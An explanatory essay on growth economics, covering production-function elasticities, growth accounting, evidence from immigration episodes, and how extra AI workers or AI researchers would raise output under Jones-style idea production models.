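# How economic output responds to more workers and to more research: elasticities in growth models and what they imply for advanced AI

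## Production functions, elasticities and the two uses of labour

Growth theory tries to explain why economic output per person rises over decades and centuries. Its models reduce an economy to a few inputs: labour, capital (machines, buildings, software) and technology, which here means the stock of ideas about how to make things. Labour enters these models in two ways. Most workers produce goods and services directly, for example by baking bread or auditing accounts. A small minority do research, which produces ideas that make other people's work more productive.

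AI could add to either group. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start with machines that take over tasks in ordinary production, then ask whether anything changes when machines also take over the search for ideas. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, separate the two cases in much the same way. If AI supplies a great many new workers, does output rise more when they make things or when they do research? The case for research is that one good idea can help everybody, but Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, among others, have argued that most of the gain will come from ordinary work across the economy. The usual measure for comparing the two is the elasticity, and defining it requires a production function.

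### From inputs to output

A production function is a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Growth models very often use this one, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

Y is output, the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. K is the stock of capital. L is production labour, the workers (or hours of work) used to make those goods and services. A is the level of technology. It multiplies L, so doubling A raises output as much as doubling L. The exponent α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to labour.

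We can estimate α, capital's exponent, from the share of output that goes to capital. In a competitive market, firms pay a worker roughly what one more worker would add to output, and they pay for machines on the same principle. Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain, in the first version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that under Cobb–Douglas each input's share of output then equals its exponent. They put capital's historical share in rich countries at about a third. Recent US figures, discussed below, suggest a share nearer 0.4, which would make labour's exponent 0.6.

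The two exponents add up to 1, and Jones (2021) gives the standard argument for this in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. A firm that wants to double its output can build an identical factory on identical land and staff it with identical workers, and it should then get exactly twice the output. Economists call this property constant returns to scale. The firm does not have to invent its product again, because both factories can use the same blueprint. So doubling K and L doubles Y, while doubling A as well roughly triples Y (2^1.6 ≈ 3.0, if α is 0.4).

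This extra return to ideas makes the contribution of research hard to measure. Under constant returns, paying workers and capital owners what they add uses up all of output, so inventors cannot also be paid for everything their ideas add. Trammell and Korinek cite the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating firms capture only about 2% of the value they create. One can therefore estimate a rough elasticity from the wage bill for production labour, but not for researchers.

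### What an elasticity measures

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an output elasticity as the percentage change in output that follows from a one percent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. For production labour, the elasticity is (∂Y/∂L)·(L/Y), which is the output that one more unit of labour adds, rescaled so that both changes are in percentages. The paper also notes that a power function has a constant elasticity equal to its exponent.

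It is easy to check by hand. Take α = 0.4, set A to 1, and start with 100 units of capital and 100 workers:

- At the start, Y = 100^0.4 × 100^0.6 = 100.
- With one more worker, Y = 100^0.4 × 101^0.6 ≈ 100.6.

One percent more labour has produced 0.6 percent more output, so the elasticity is 0.6. The new worker adds less than the average worker because there are no new machines. If capital also rises to 101, output rises to exactly 101.

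Multiplying the percentage change in labour by its elasticity gives a good approximation of the change in output only when the change is small. With capital fixed and an elasticity of 0.6, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, while the approximation gives 1.60.

### Growth accounting

The same function gives a way to take a year's growth apart. For small changes,

growth of Y = α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L + a remainder.

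Growth accounting divides output growth into the contributions of capital, labour and total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the growth left over after counting the growth in capital and labour.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has the numbers for American private business outside farming in 2025. Output grew 2.6%, capital 2.7% and labour 1.1%, where the labour figure covers both hours and the mix of skills. Using 0.4 and 0.6 as weights, the sum is

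2.6 − (0.4 × 2.7 + 0.6 × 1.1) ≈ 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9.

The bureau's own figure for TFP growth is 0.8%. The difference comes from rounding and from the bureau's use of exact cost shares as weights.

Some of that 0.8% may come from new ideas, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics says the residual also reflects efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses, and "other factors". TFP can therefore fall without any loss of ideas. Jones mentions Italy and Spain, where TFP fell for two decades, and reasons that the stock of ideas can hardly have shrunk, so workers and capital must have been misallocated.

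Productivity growth figures are also easy to misread because economists measure productivity in two ways, often under the same name. TFP, as the bureau defines it, multiplies the whole production function, while A in the formula above multiplies only labour. Growth of 0.8% in TFP is therefore equivalent to growth of about 1.3% in A (0.8 divided by labour's exponent of 0.6).

Growth accounting can also be done per hour of labour. American output per hour rose 2.2% in 2025. The bureau attributes 0.9 points of that to capital deepening, which is growth in capital per hour worked, 0.4 points to a better-qualified workforce and 0.8 points to TFP. The parts again don't sum exactly because of rounding.

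Jones does a similar calculation for US growth since the 1950s and finds that capital contributed nothing. Of roughly 2% annual growth in output per person, he attributes 0.5 points to education, 0.2 to a rising share of people in work, and 1.3 to TFP (expressed as a multiplier on labour). This is compatible with the bureau's result because the two measure capital's contribution differently. The bureau counts every increase in machines per hour worked, while Jones counts only increases in capital relative to output, and that ratio has barely moved. Firms bought more machines because better technology and better-educated workers had made them worth buying, so his method credits the machines to technology and education. The bureau's figure for technology is 0.8 points and Jones's is 1.3 partly because his includes the growth from capital that firms added in response to better technology.

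### Where technology comes from

None of this explains why A grows. The three classic models differ mainly on that point.

Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) examines how far capital alone can raise output per worker. People in the model save a constant fraction of output and invest it. When each worker has little capital, this investment is more than enough to equip new workers, so capital per worker rises. But each additional unit of capital per worker adds less output than the last. With α = 0.4, doubling capital per worker raises output per worker by 32%, and adding the same amount of capital again raises it by only 23 more points. Eventually investment is just enough to equip new workers. Capital and output per worker then stop rising, and total output grows only as fast as the labour force. To get lasting growth in living standards, Solow had to assume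 that technology, A, improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. The model does not include research, so it cannot show what more research would do.

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) explains technological progress within the growth model. It starts from the premise that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, contrasts ideas with capital by noting that one more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet could make any number of workers more productive. In Romer's model, the flow of new ideas is proportional to both research effort and the stock of existing ideas. Doubling the stock doubles the number of new ideas each researcher finds, so a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate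 forever.

This strong result depends almost entirely on the assumption of proportionality. Romer himself wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and defended the assumption by arguing that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out.

The trouble is that his equation also makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Rich countries have multiplied their research workforces, and their growth rates have not followed. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made this objection and proposed a modified model, which has since become the standard tool for the questions at issue here. In its current notation the key equation, the idea production function, is

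g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, in percent per year. R is research input, either the number of researchers or spending on research and development. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. In words, technology grows faster when more people do research, and more slowly the more advanced it already is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster ideas arrive when there are more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make ideas arrive twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, ideas arrive only about 41% faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much the growth from a given research effort falls as A rises. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves that growth.

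Many papers write the equation with φ (phi) instead of β, where β = 1 − φ. The conversion matters because, as Jones explains, a positive β can describe two different cases. When β is between 0 and 1, old discoveries help researchers make new ones, but not enough to sustain the same percentage growth. When β is above 1, old discoveries on balance make new ones harder to find, presumably because researchers took the easy ones first.

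Romer's model is the special case λ = 1, β = 0. If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires R to keep rising. For g_A to stay constant, the growth of R^λ has to offset the decline of A^(−β). If research input grows at rate n, that means λ·n = β·g_A, so technology grows at λ·n/β. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research drives technology, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows, which in the original model is determined by population growth. If β were negative, growth would speed up even with constant research input. Trammell and Korinek infer from the historical record that economies have not worked that way so far.

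### Levels and growth rates

The effect of a one-time increase in research depends on the sign of β. Suppose technology grows 1% a year, and the number of researchers doubles relative to its previous path and stays doubled.

In Romer's version, growth rises permanently from 1% to 2%, which is a growth effect. After a century, technology is about 2.7 times what it would have been, and the gap keeps widening.

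For the Jones version, we set λ = β = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple (these are not realistic estimates) and assume that the number of researchers grows 1% a year both before and after the doubling. Growth again jumps to 2%, but new ideas become harder to find as A rises above its old path. By the time A is 50% above that path, growth has slowed to 1.33%. After a century, A is about 63% above it. Growth gradually returns to 1%, and A approaches twice its old path. This is a level effect, meaning that output ends up permanently higher but its growth rate returns to where it was.

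In the Jones model, everything except growth in the number of people has only a level effect in the long run, including more education and a larger share of the workforce in research. Yet Jones estimates that these level effects account for more than 80% of US growth in output per person since 1950, while population growth contributed perhaps 0.3 percentage points out of 2. Economies take a long time to move from one growth path to another, and during that time a level effect looks the same as a higher long-run growth rate.

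An elasticity means little unless we know what is held fixed and for how long, which complicates the comparison between production and research. One percent more production workers raises output by 0.6% while the stock of machines is fixed, and by 1% once firms have equipped the new workers. One percent more researchers adds nothing to output at first. It immediately raises the growth rate of technology by λ percent of its previous value, and eventually raises output by λ/β percent. Comparing 0.6 with λ/β therefore sets a quick response with capital fixed against one that may take decades and in which capital has had time to adjust.

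## What more workers do to output

The elasticity of 0.6 for production labour came from a worked example, but it also follows from the production function in two steps. Hold capital and technology fixed and differentiate Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α) with respect to L:

∂Y/∂L = (1−α) · Y/L

One more worker adds a fraction 1−α of what the average worker produces, Y/L. The elasticity is this added output multiplied by L/Y, which equals 1−α.

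### Reading the elasticity from pay

Estimating this elasticity from labour's share of income relies on firms paying workers what one more worker would add. Competition leads them to do so, because a firm that has to accept the going wage, w, keeps hiring until the next worker would add no more than she costs. At that point w = ∂Y/∂L, and multiplying both sides by L/Y gives

w·L/Y = (∂Y/∂L) · (L/Y)

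The left side is total pay as a share of output, and the right side is the elasticity of output with respect to labour. In any competitive economy, the two are equal for small changes in labour, with or without a Cobb–Douglas function. Cobb–Douglas adds only that the elasticity stays constant when the changes are large.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labour's share of output in American nonfarm business at 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. The bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a slightly lower figure for the same quarter. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000. Taken at face value, these figures imply that 1% more labour raised output by 0.64% in 2000 and raises it by only 0.53% now.

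Labour's share of income can understate its elasticity. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of output is profit beyond the normal return on capital, because firms face little competition and can charge more than their products cost to make. These firms hire fewer workers than they would under competition, because selling more would lower their prices, and they pay workers less than they add to output. Labour's elasticity then equals its share of costs, 0.53 / 0.9 ≈ 0.59, rather than its share of income, 0.53.

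Labour's share dropped by almost a percentage point between the first and second quarters of 2026. Production methods don't change that fast, so part of the recent fall seems to have another cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that over those three months labour costs per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 1.3%, while all other payments per unit, which include profits, rose at a rate of 14%.

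The longer decline in the labour share is harder to interpret, because the share alone doesn't show whether the elasticity has fallen too. GDN Online, a news site, lists globalisation and weaker unions among the causes. Weaker bargaining power can lower pay without changing how much another worker would add to output. But if firms have moved some of their workers' tasks to machines, α has risen and the elasticity has fallen.

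Self-employment causes a different problem, because a shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her shop, and nobody records the split. The bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. It also leaves out government, non-profit institutions and owner-occupied housing, so its figure covers only about three-quarters of the economy. A broader measure gives a lower number. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports Commerce Department data in which employees' pay and benefits make up less than half of gross domestic income. Gross domestic income includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes, nearly all of which counts as capital income.

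The Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth accounts provide another check. Their 2025 growth rates for capital, labour and the two combined imply that the Bureau gives labour a weight of about 0.62, though rounding alone means the weight could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.69.

So 0.6 is a reasonable round number rather than a measurement. Erdil and Barnett also use it in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, while Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use 0.7 in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. The choice makes a modest difference. Doubling the workforce with capital fixed multiplies output by 1.44 if the elasticity is 0.53, by 1.52 if it is 0.6 and by 1.62 if it is 0.7.

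### After firms buy more machines

Capital doesn't stay fixed for long, because extra workers make each machine more valuable. When the workforce doubles, one more unit of capital adds 52% more output than before, so firms have a strong reason to invest. Total saving also rises because output has risen.

To see where this ends, it helps to rearrange the production function so that capital appears only as a ratio to output. Dividing both sides by Y^α and then taking the power 1/(1−α) gives

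Y = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) · A · L

In Solow's model, the ratio K/Y settles at a level that depends on the saving rate, how fast capital wears out and how fast the economy grows. The number of workers doesn't affect any of these. Once K/Y returns to that level, output is proportional to L, so the labour elasticity is 1.

The table shows this adjustment after the workforce doubles. In the calculation, α is 0.4, people save a constant share of output, capital wears out at 5% a year and technology improves at 2% a year. Every figure is relative to what would have happened without the extra workers.

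| Time since the doubling | Output | Output per worker | Return on extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| 10 years | 1.69 | 0.84 | 1.29 |
| 20 years | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 40 years | 1.91 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Eventually | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under Cobb–Douglas, each worker earns a fixed fraction, 1−α, of output per worker, so wages also fall by about a quarter and then recover.

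The recovery in the table is slow because people keep saving the same share of their income even though investment now pays much better. If the higher return leads them to save more, or attracts money from abroad, capital catches up sooner, but the long-run elasticity is 1 either way.

### Land

People can build more machines, but they can't build more land. Call the amount of land D and add it to the production function, with exponents a, b and d that sum to 1:

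Y = K^a · L^b · D^d

In the long run K rises in proportion to Y, so we can replace K^a with Y^a, up to a constant. Technology is constant here, so we leave it out. Collecting the Y terms gives Y^(1−a) ∝ L^b. The long-run labour elasticity is therefore b/(1−a), which equals b/(b+d) because a + b + d = 1.

Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%, with no clear upward trend. Land rent is part of the 40% of income that doesn't go to labour, so a 5% share for land leaves 35% for capital that people can produce. The elasticity with capital fixed is still 0.6, but the long-run elasticity falls from 1 to 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92. Doubling the workforce then eventually multiplies output by 1.90, and output per worker stays about 5% below its old path permanently. With a land share of 10%, the long-run elasticity would be 0.86 and the permanent loss in output per worker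 about 9%.

This is a modest drag, but it assumes that land's share stays constant as the economy grows. If land is hard to replace with other inputs, its share rises and so does the drag. Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will be a hard limit soon, and note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

### What happened when populations jumped

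Migrants normally go where wages are rising, so we can learn little about how immigrants affect wages by simply comparing wages and immigration. Economists have therefore looked for episodes in which large numbers of people entered an economy within a few years for political reasons.

Between the end of 1989 and 1997, over 710,000 Russian Jews moved to Israel and raised its working-age population by 15%. Cohen and Hsieh (2000), in *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel*, compared the effects with the predictions of a growth model much like Solow's. In 1990 and 1991, at the height of the influx, the average wages of native Israelis fell and the return on capital rose, as the model predicts. By 1997 both were back at their earlier levels. Cohen and Hsieh attribute this to an investment boom set off by the high return on capital.

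That was quicker than a constant saving rate would allow. Under the table's assumptions, if all the immigrants had arrived on one day, wages would have been 5% lower at first and still 4% lower seven years later. Israeli investment seems to have responded to the return on capital, which gives some support to the view that capital adjusts within years rather than decades, at least when the inflow is this small.

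Still, Israel is one country, and something else in the 1990s may have helped wages recover. There is also some disagreement about the outcome. *The macroeconomic effects of immigration* simulated Israel's economy with and without the newcomers and found that without them, GDP and investment would have been considerably lower but real wages higher.

Algeria's independence in 1962 sent a sudden wave of repatriates to France. Edo (2020), in *The Impact of Immigration on Wage Dynamics*, compared its effect on the wages of existing residents across French regions. The inflow lowered regional wages between 1962 and 1968, but wages were back at their pre-shock level 15 years after it. This pattern again fits the model, although some of the recovery could have come from workers moving to other regions rather than from new capital.

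Neither episode settles whether a larger population can end up richer per head, which would put the long-run elasticity above 1. The best-known test is West Germany, which took in about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from other countries after the Second World War. Its population grew by almost 20%. *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters, 2022) compared counties that received many refugees with counties that received few, and fitted a model in which more people in a place lead to more ideas there. The model implies that the refugees raised income per head across the country by about 12% after 25 years. With 20% more people, that means about 34% more output, or an elasticity of roughly 1.6. Production labour accounts for only part of this, because the gain in income per head in the model comes from ideas.

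Ciccone and Nimczik (2024), in a comment also titled *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, found that for 1961 and several other years, Peters had divided each county's GDP by an old German statistic that adds twice the net inflow of commuters to the population. When they divided by the actual population, the effect of refugees on GDP per head was statistically insignificant in all but one of their regressions. However, a refugee share 10 percentage points higher in 1950 was associated with GDP per worker 6–8% higher in 1961. Peters (2024), in *Update regarding data source*, replied that he had meant to measure output per worker, and that his results barely change when he uses the proper count of workers.

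The correction matters less here than it first appears to, because output per worker is also the right measure for a labour elasticity. The bigger worry is that refugees didn't settle at random. When Ciccone and Nimczik compared counties within the same state, with no other adjustment, output per worker was lower where more refugees had settled. The positive effect appears only after adjusting for pre-war income and other differences between counties.

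Peters had tried to get around this by using each county's distance from the regions that expelled the refugees, reasoning that distance affected how many arrived but not how the county would otherwise have grown. But within Bavaria, distance didn't predict where refugees went. When Ciccone and Nimczik reran the analysis and let one of the control variables, distance from the East German border, have a different effect in Bavaria, Peters's positive estimates became negative and statistically insignificant.

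The occupation zones allow a cleaner comparison. The American zone admitted refugees after 1945 while the French zone restricted them, and the two sides of the border had looked alike before the war. Ciccone and Nimczik, in *The Long-Run Effects of Immigration*, estimate that GDP per worker and income per head are about 13% higher today on the American side because of the refugees, and hourly wages about 10% higher. The comparison can't show how much of this gain came at the expense of other places, since a growing town may attract firms that would otherwise have opened elsewhere. The effect on a whole country could therefore be much smaller.

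On balance, the evidence supports an elasticity that starts below 1 and recovers within roughly 7 to 15 years. A long-run elasticity of 1 seems a fair default. The German results suggest it could be higher, and none of these studies is precise enough to detect the few percent by which land might lower it.

### How far AI workers resemble immigrants

Trammell and Korinek liken the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the new workers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once capital has grown in proportion to the workforce.

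The same arithmetic applies when the added workers are AIs, but output per person changes differently because AIs aren't counted in the population. Suppose 100 AI workers join 100 people and can do all the same jobs. Output rises from 100 to 152, as before. Output per person rises by 52%, whereas it would fall by 24% if the new workers were human immigrants. Human wages still fall by 24% at first. The 100 people earn about 45 in total instead of 60, and the owners of the machines and the AI receive the other 106. Once capital has doubled too, total human wages return to 60 and the owners receive 140.

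This assumes that AI workers simply arrive, as immigrants do. But they run on computing hardware that somebody has to build, and money spent on chips isn't available for other equipment. Trammell and Korinek model an economy with two sectors, one where robots produce alone and one where people use equipment. Investors put their capital where it earns most, so as robots become more efficient, capital moves out of the human sector and people have less equipment to work with. If α is 0.4, wages rise only when the technology that people use improves more than two-thirds as fast as the robots do. Otherwise wages fall and don't recover as they did in Israel and France.

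How much hardware an AI worker needs therefore matters. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that computing equipment and electricity would cost about $15,000 per human-equivalent worker. They based this on a guess at how much computation a human brain does and on the price of computation in 2023, so it holds only if AI software is as efficient as the brain. Their figures for the US capital stock ($70 trillion) and labour force (165 million) imply about $424,000 of capital per worker. If both estimates are roughly right, an AI worker that needed the usual buildings and machinery would cost only about 4% more to equip than a person, and the chips would hardly delay the adjustment. An AI worker that did only desk work might need far less of the other capital.

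Immigrants also spend money. Hercowitz and Yashiv (2002), in *A Macroeconomic Experiment in Mass Immigration*, found that the Soviet immigrants to Israel reduced the employment of native Israelis, but only about a year after they arrived. In the meantime they rented flats and bought food, which raised the demand for labour before many of them had found work. An AI worker earns no wage and buys nothing, so it would not add to demand in this way unless its owners spent the proceeds. But Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mostly on capital income tend to save more than people who live on wages. If such people receive the AI's earnings and invest them, capital per worker could recover faster than after ordinary immigration.

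The mix of skills may be the largest difference. An elasticity of 0.6 applies when every kind of labour grows by the same percentage. The elasticity for a single kind of work is that work's share of income. If the jobs that AI can do earn 15% of national income, one percent more of that work adds about 0.15% to output, and doubling it adds about 11%, provided other kinds of labour don't become a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek expect immigrants with unusual skills to raise the total pay of the people already there, even though wages may fall in the occupations where the newcomers are relatively strongest. An AI that could write software but not repair a roof would resemble these immigrants in its effect, and roofers would have more to gain from it than programmers would.

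## What more research does to output, and how long it takes

Extra researchers, unlike extra production workers, raise output only as their ideas arrive. The Jones idea production function shows how large the eventual gain is:

g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose research input R becomes, and remains, twice what it would otherwise have been. Technology A immediately grows 2^λ times as fast, but as A rises above its old path, A^(−β) falls and growth slows. Growth returns to its old rate once A^β is 2^λ times what it would have been, because the fall in A^(−β) then offsets the rise in R^λ. From then on, A stays at 2^(λ/β) times its old path.

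More generally, multiplying research by m has the lasting effect of multiplying technology, A, by m^(λ/β), so one percent more research eventually raises A by λ/β percent. Output is proportional to A once capital has adjusted, so the long-run elasticity of output with respect to research is also λ/β, provided the extra researchers don't come from production jobs.

### The path to the new level

The same equation shows how long this takes. The growth rate g_A is dA/dt divided by A, so multiplying both sides by A^β gives

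A^(β−1) · dA/dt = θ · R^λ

The left side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Hence

d(A^β)/dt = β · θ · R^λ

A no longer appears on the right, so A^β adds up all past research, with each year's input entering as R^λ to allow for duplication. Jones calls this total the cumulative amount of "effective" research.

Now set A to 1 at the moment research jumps, and let g be the steady growth rate of technology on the old path. After t years on that path, A^β would have reached e^(βgt), a gain of e^(βgt) − 1. With m times the research, each year's addition is m^λ times as large, so A^β reaches 1 + m^λ · (e^(βgt) − 1) instead. Dividing by e^(βgt) and taking the power 1/β gives technology relative to its old path:

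[m^λ − (m^λ − 1) · e^(−βgt)]^(1/β)

This equals 1 at the start and approaches m^(λ/β) as the exponential term dies away.

The table shows how far technology rises above its old path when research doubles. It uses λ = 1 and β = 2.86, the values that *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses for research spending, and sets g at 1% a year. That growth rate is roughly what Jones attributes to new ideas in the United States since the 1950s. He attributes another 0.3 points of productivity growth to better use of existing workers and capital, for instance because discrimination kept fewer women and Black Americans out of jobs that suited them. The table repeats the calculation with both λ and β halved.

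| Years after research doubles | λ = 1, β = 2.86 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 3.8% |
| 25 | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| 50 | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| 100 | 26.1% | 21.1% |
| Eventually | 27.4% | 27.4% |

Both columns end at 27% because λ/β is 0.35 in both. The ratio determines the long-run level, while the individual values of λ and β determine how quickly technology approaches it. With λ = 1, growth jumps from 1% to 2%, then falls to 1.6% after ten years and 1.3% after 25. With λ = 0.5, it jumps only to 1.4%. Technology gets halfway to its new path in about 19 years with λ = 1 and 43 years with λ = 0.5.

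We can't tell from a record of steady growth which column is right. Steady growth requires λ·n = β·g, where n is the growth rate of research input and g is the growth rate of technology. Both columns have the same λ/β, so both describe an economy in which research grows 2.86% a year and technology grows 1%. Trammell and Korinek make the same point about published estimates, which determine λ/β but not whether λ and β are both low or both high.

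This also gives a way to understand the 27%. If research input grows 2.86% a year, it doubles every 24 years anyway. A sudden doubling puts research input 24 years ahead of schedule, and technology eventually ends up 24 years ahead too. With technology growing 1% a year, 24 years of progress comes to about 27%.

The extra growth lasts much longer when β is small. Jones calculates that after growth jumps from 1% to 2%, it takes 8 years to fall halfway back if β is 5, 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1 and 203 years if β is 0.2. If β is 0.2 and λ is 1, doubling research would eventually make technology 32 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

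The increase in research also has to be permanent. If research in the first column returns to its old path after ten years, technology is 8% ahead then, but the lead shrinks to about 5% by year 25 and 3% by year 50. The lead shrinks because the extra research has used up some of the easier ideas, so researchers now make slower progress than they would have on the old path.

If research input stops growing, perhaps because the population does, technology grows ever more slowly, which Cunningham and colleagues call "fizzling out". Doubling a constant research workforce still eventually raises technology above its old path by the same factor of 2^(λ/β), but it takes longer. With λ = 1, β = 2.86 and technology growing 1% a year before the doubling, technology would be 13% above its old path after 25 years and 21% above it after a century.

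Output takes longer to respond than technology because firms need time to add machines. If capital adjusts at the pace calculated earlier for a doubled workforce, then in the first column's case doubling research raises output by about 5% after ten years and 12% after 25. Faster investment, like Israel's in the 1990s, would bring these figures closer to the 8% and 15.5% in the table.

*Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy* (Atkeson and Burstein, 2019) similarly finds that innovation subsidies of a reasonable size have only modest scope to raise output over 20 years, although they could raise welfare substantially. Both can be true if much of the benefit comes later.

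### Technology that multiplies labour, and technology that multiplies everything

Many empirical papers measure technology by TFP rather than by A. With a labour exponent of 0.6, TFP equals A^0.6, so a 27% rise in A is the same as a 16% rise in TFP.

Changing the units also changes β. Substituting A = TFP^(1/0.6) into the idea production function turns A^(−β) into TFP^(−β/0.6), so β becomes 2.86/0.6, or about 4.8. λ doesn't change, so the long-run elasticity of technology with respect to research spending falls from 0.35 to 0.21.

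Both numbers are correct. The elasticity of 0.21 measures how much output would rise if firms added no capital in response to the new ideas. In practice, higher TFP makes capital more productive, so firms buy more of it and output eventually rises by 0.35%. The labour elasticity is likewise 0.6 with capital fixed and 1 after capital has adjusted. The ratio of the research elasticity to the labour elasticity is the same whether capital is fixed (0.21 to 0.6) or has adjusted (0.35 to 1). Comparing 0.35 with 0.6 would overstate the effect of research relative to labour, and comparing 0.21 with 1 would understate it.

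Korinek and colleagues assume that TFP grows 1% a year without AI, which means that A grows 1.67% a year. With this faster baseline growth, doubling research spending puts A about 12% above its old path after ten years, 20% after 25, and eventually the same 27%.

### Four quantities called the R&D elasticity

Economists use "R&D elasticity" and similar terms for at least four different quantities. The table gives their values for the example with λ = 1 and β = 2.86, where β refers to research spending and A multiplies labour.

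| What rises by 1% | What responds | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Level of technology in the long run | λ/(β − λ) | 0.54 |
| Research spending | Level of technology in the long run | λ/β | 0.35 |
| Accumulated effective research | Level of technology at once | 1/β | 0.35 |
| Research spending | Growth rate of technology | λ, fading to 0 | 1, fading to 0 |

Measuring research by the number of researchers gives a different answer from measuring it by spending, because researchers' pay rises as technology improves. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) adjusts for this by dividing R&D spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. If wages are proportional to A, spending R hires R/A researchers, and replacing the number of researchers with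 R/A adds λ to β. Korinek and colleagues got 2.86 this way. They started with an estimate of 3.1 for TFP and researchers, multiplied it by 0.6 to get 1.86 for labour-multiplying technology, and added 1 to convert from researchers to spending.

Permanently doubling the number of researchers therefore raises technology by 45% in the long run, rather than 27%. But wages also rise by 45%, so with twice as many researchers to pay, the research bill ends up 2.9 times as high as it would have been without the doubling. This conversion may not apply to AI researchers, because their cost depends on chips and electricity and need not rise with human wages.

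The figure for researchers also implies that a larger population could end up richer per head. If a fixed share of people do research, 1% more people means 1% more researchers and eventually 0.54% more output per person, so total output eventually rises by about 1.54%.

In all these cases, the relevant research is the whole world's. Jones warns against applying the model to one country at a time, since nobody thinks that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only because of ideas discovered there. If a country that does a quarter of the world's research doubles its research spending, the world total rises by 25% and technology eventually rises by about 8%, with most of the benefit going to other countries.

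Many studies of firms and industries relate productivity to an accumulated R&D stock rather than to current research. In the Jones model, technology depends on such a stock with an elasticity of 1/β. This stock elasticity equals the spending elasticity in the table only because λ is 1. If λ were 0.5 and β were 1.43, the stock elasticity would be 0.70, but the spending elasticity would still be 0.35.

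Raising the stock by 1% is also much harder than raising this year's spending by 1%. In the example, a year's research adds only about 2.9% to the stock, so doubling research for one year raises technology by about 1%. A stock elasticity of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean that a 1% larger R&D budget raises output by 0.35% within the year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts R&D and software as capital, alongside machine tools and buildings. Jones objects that this method treats ideas as though only one firm could use them at a time, and that it subtracts part of their contribution from measured TFP. Bloom and his co-authors add that contribution back before comparing productivity growth with research effort.

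Elasticities of growth are perhaps the easiest to misread. In an example from Korinek and colleagues, a 5% increase in research input raises TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05% a year. Even with an elasticity of 1, TFP after a year is therefore only 0.05% higher than it would have been without the extra research, not 5% higher.

### Models in which more research raises growth permanently

If β is 0, as in Romer's model, the extra growth never fades and λ/β has no finite value. Bloom and colleagues call this constant research productivity, meaning that the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers doesn't change over time.

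This disagreement makes only a modest difference over a decade. With λ = 1 and baseline growth of 1%, doubling research raises technology by 10.5% after ten years in Romer's model and by 8.1% in the Jones model. Halving both λ and β in the Jones model makes a bigger difference, reducing the gain to 3.8%, although the long-run elasticity stays the same. Without that change, the gain after 25 years is 28% in Romer's model and 15.5% in the Jones model.

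In the late 1990s Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others proposed models that kept permanent growth effects while answering Jones's objection to Romer's model. In these models a larger population develops more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate.

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, put the competing theories into one framework. In it, the number of products is proportional to L^k, where L is the population, and a share s of people do research. The number of researchers per product is therefore proportional to s · L^(1−k). If k is exactly 1, this number depends only on s. Doubling the population then brings a one-time gain from greater variety, while doubling s permanently doubles the growth rate of efficiency in making each product.

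According to this theory, extra researchers have the same effect as a larger population if they develop new products in proportion to their numbers, and the same effect as a higher research share if they improve existing products.

This result, however, holds only if k is exactly 1 and β is zero for each product. If k is below 1, each product gets more researchers as the population grows, and growth keeps rising, as in Romer's model. If k is above 1, research per product falls and long-run growth again depends on population growth. Jones concluded that nobody could say which theory fits best without estimates of these parameters.

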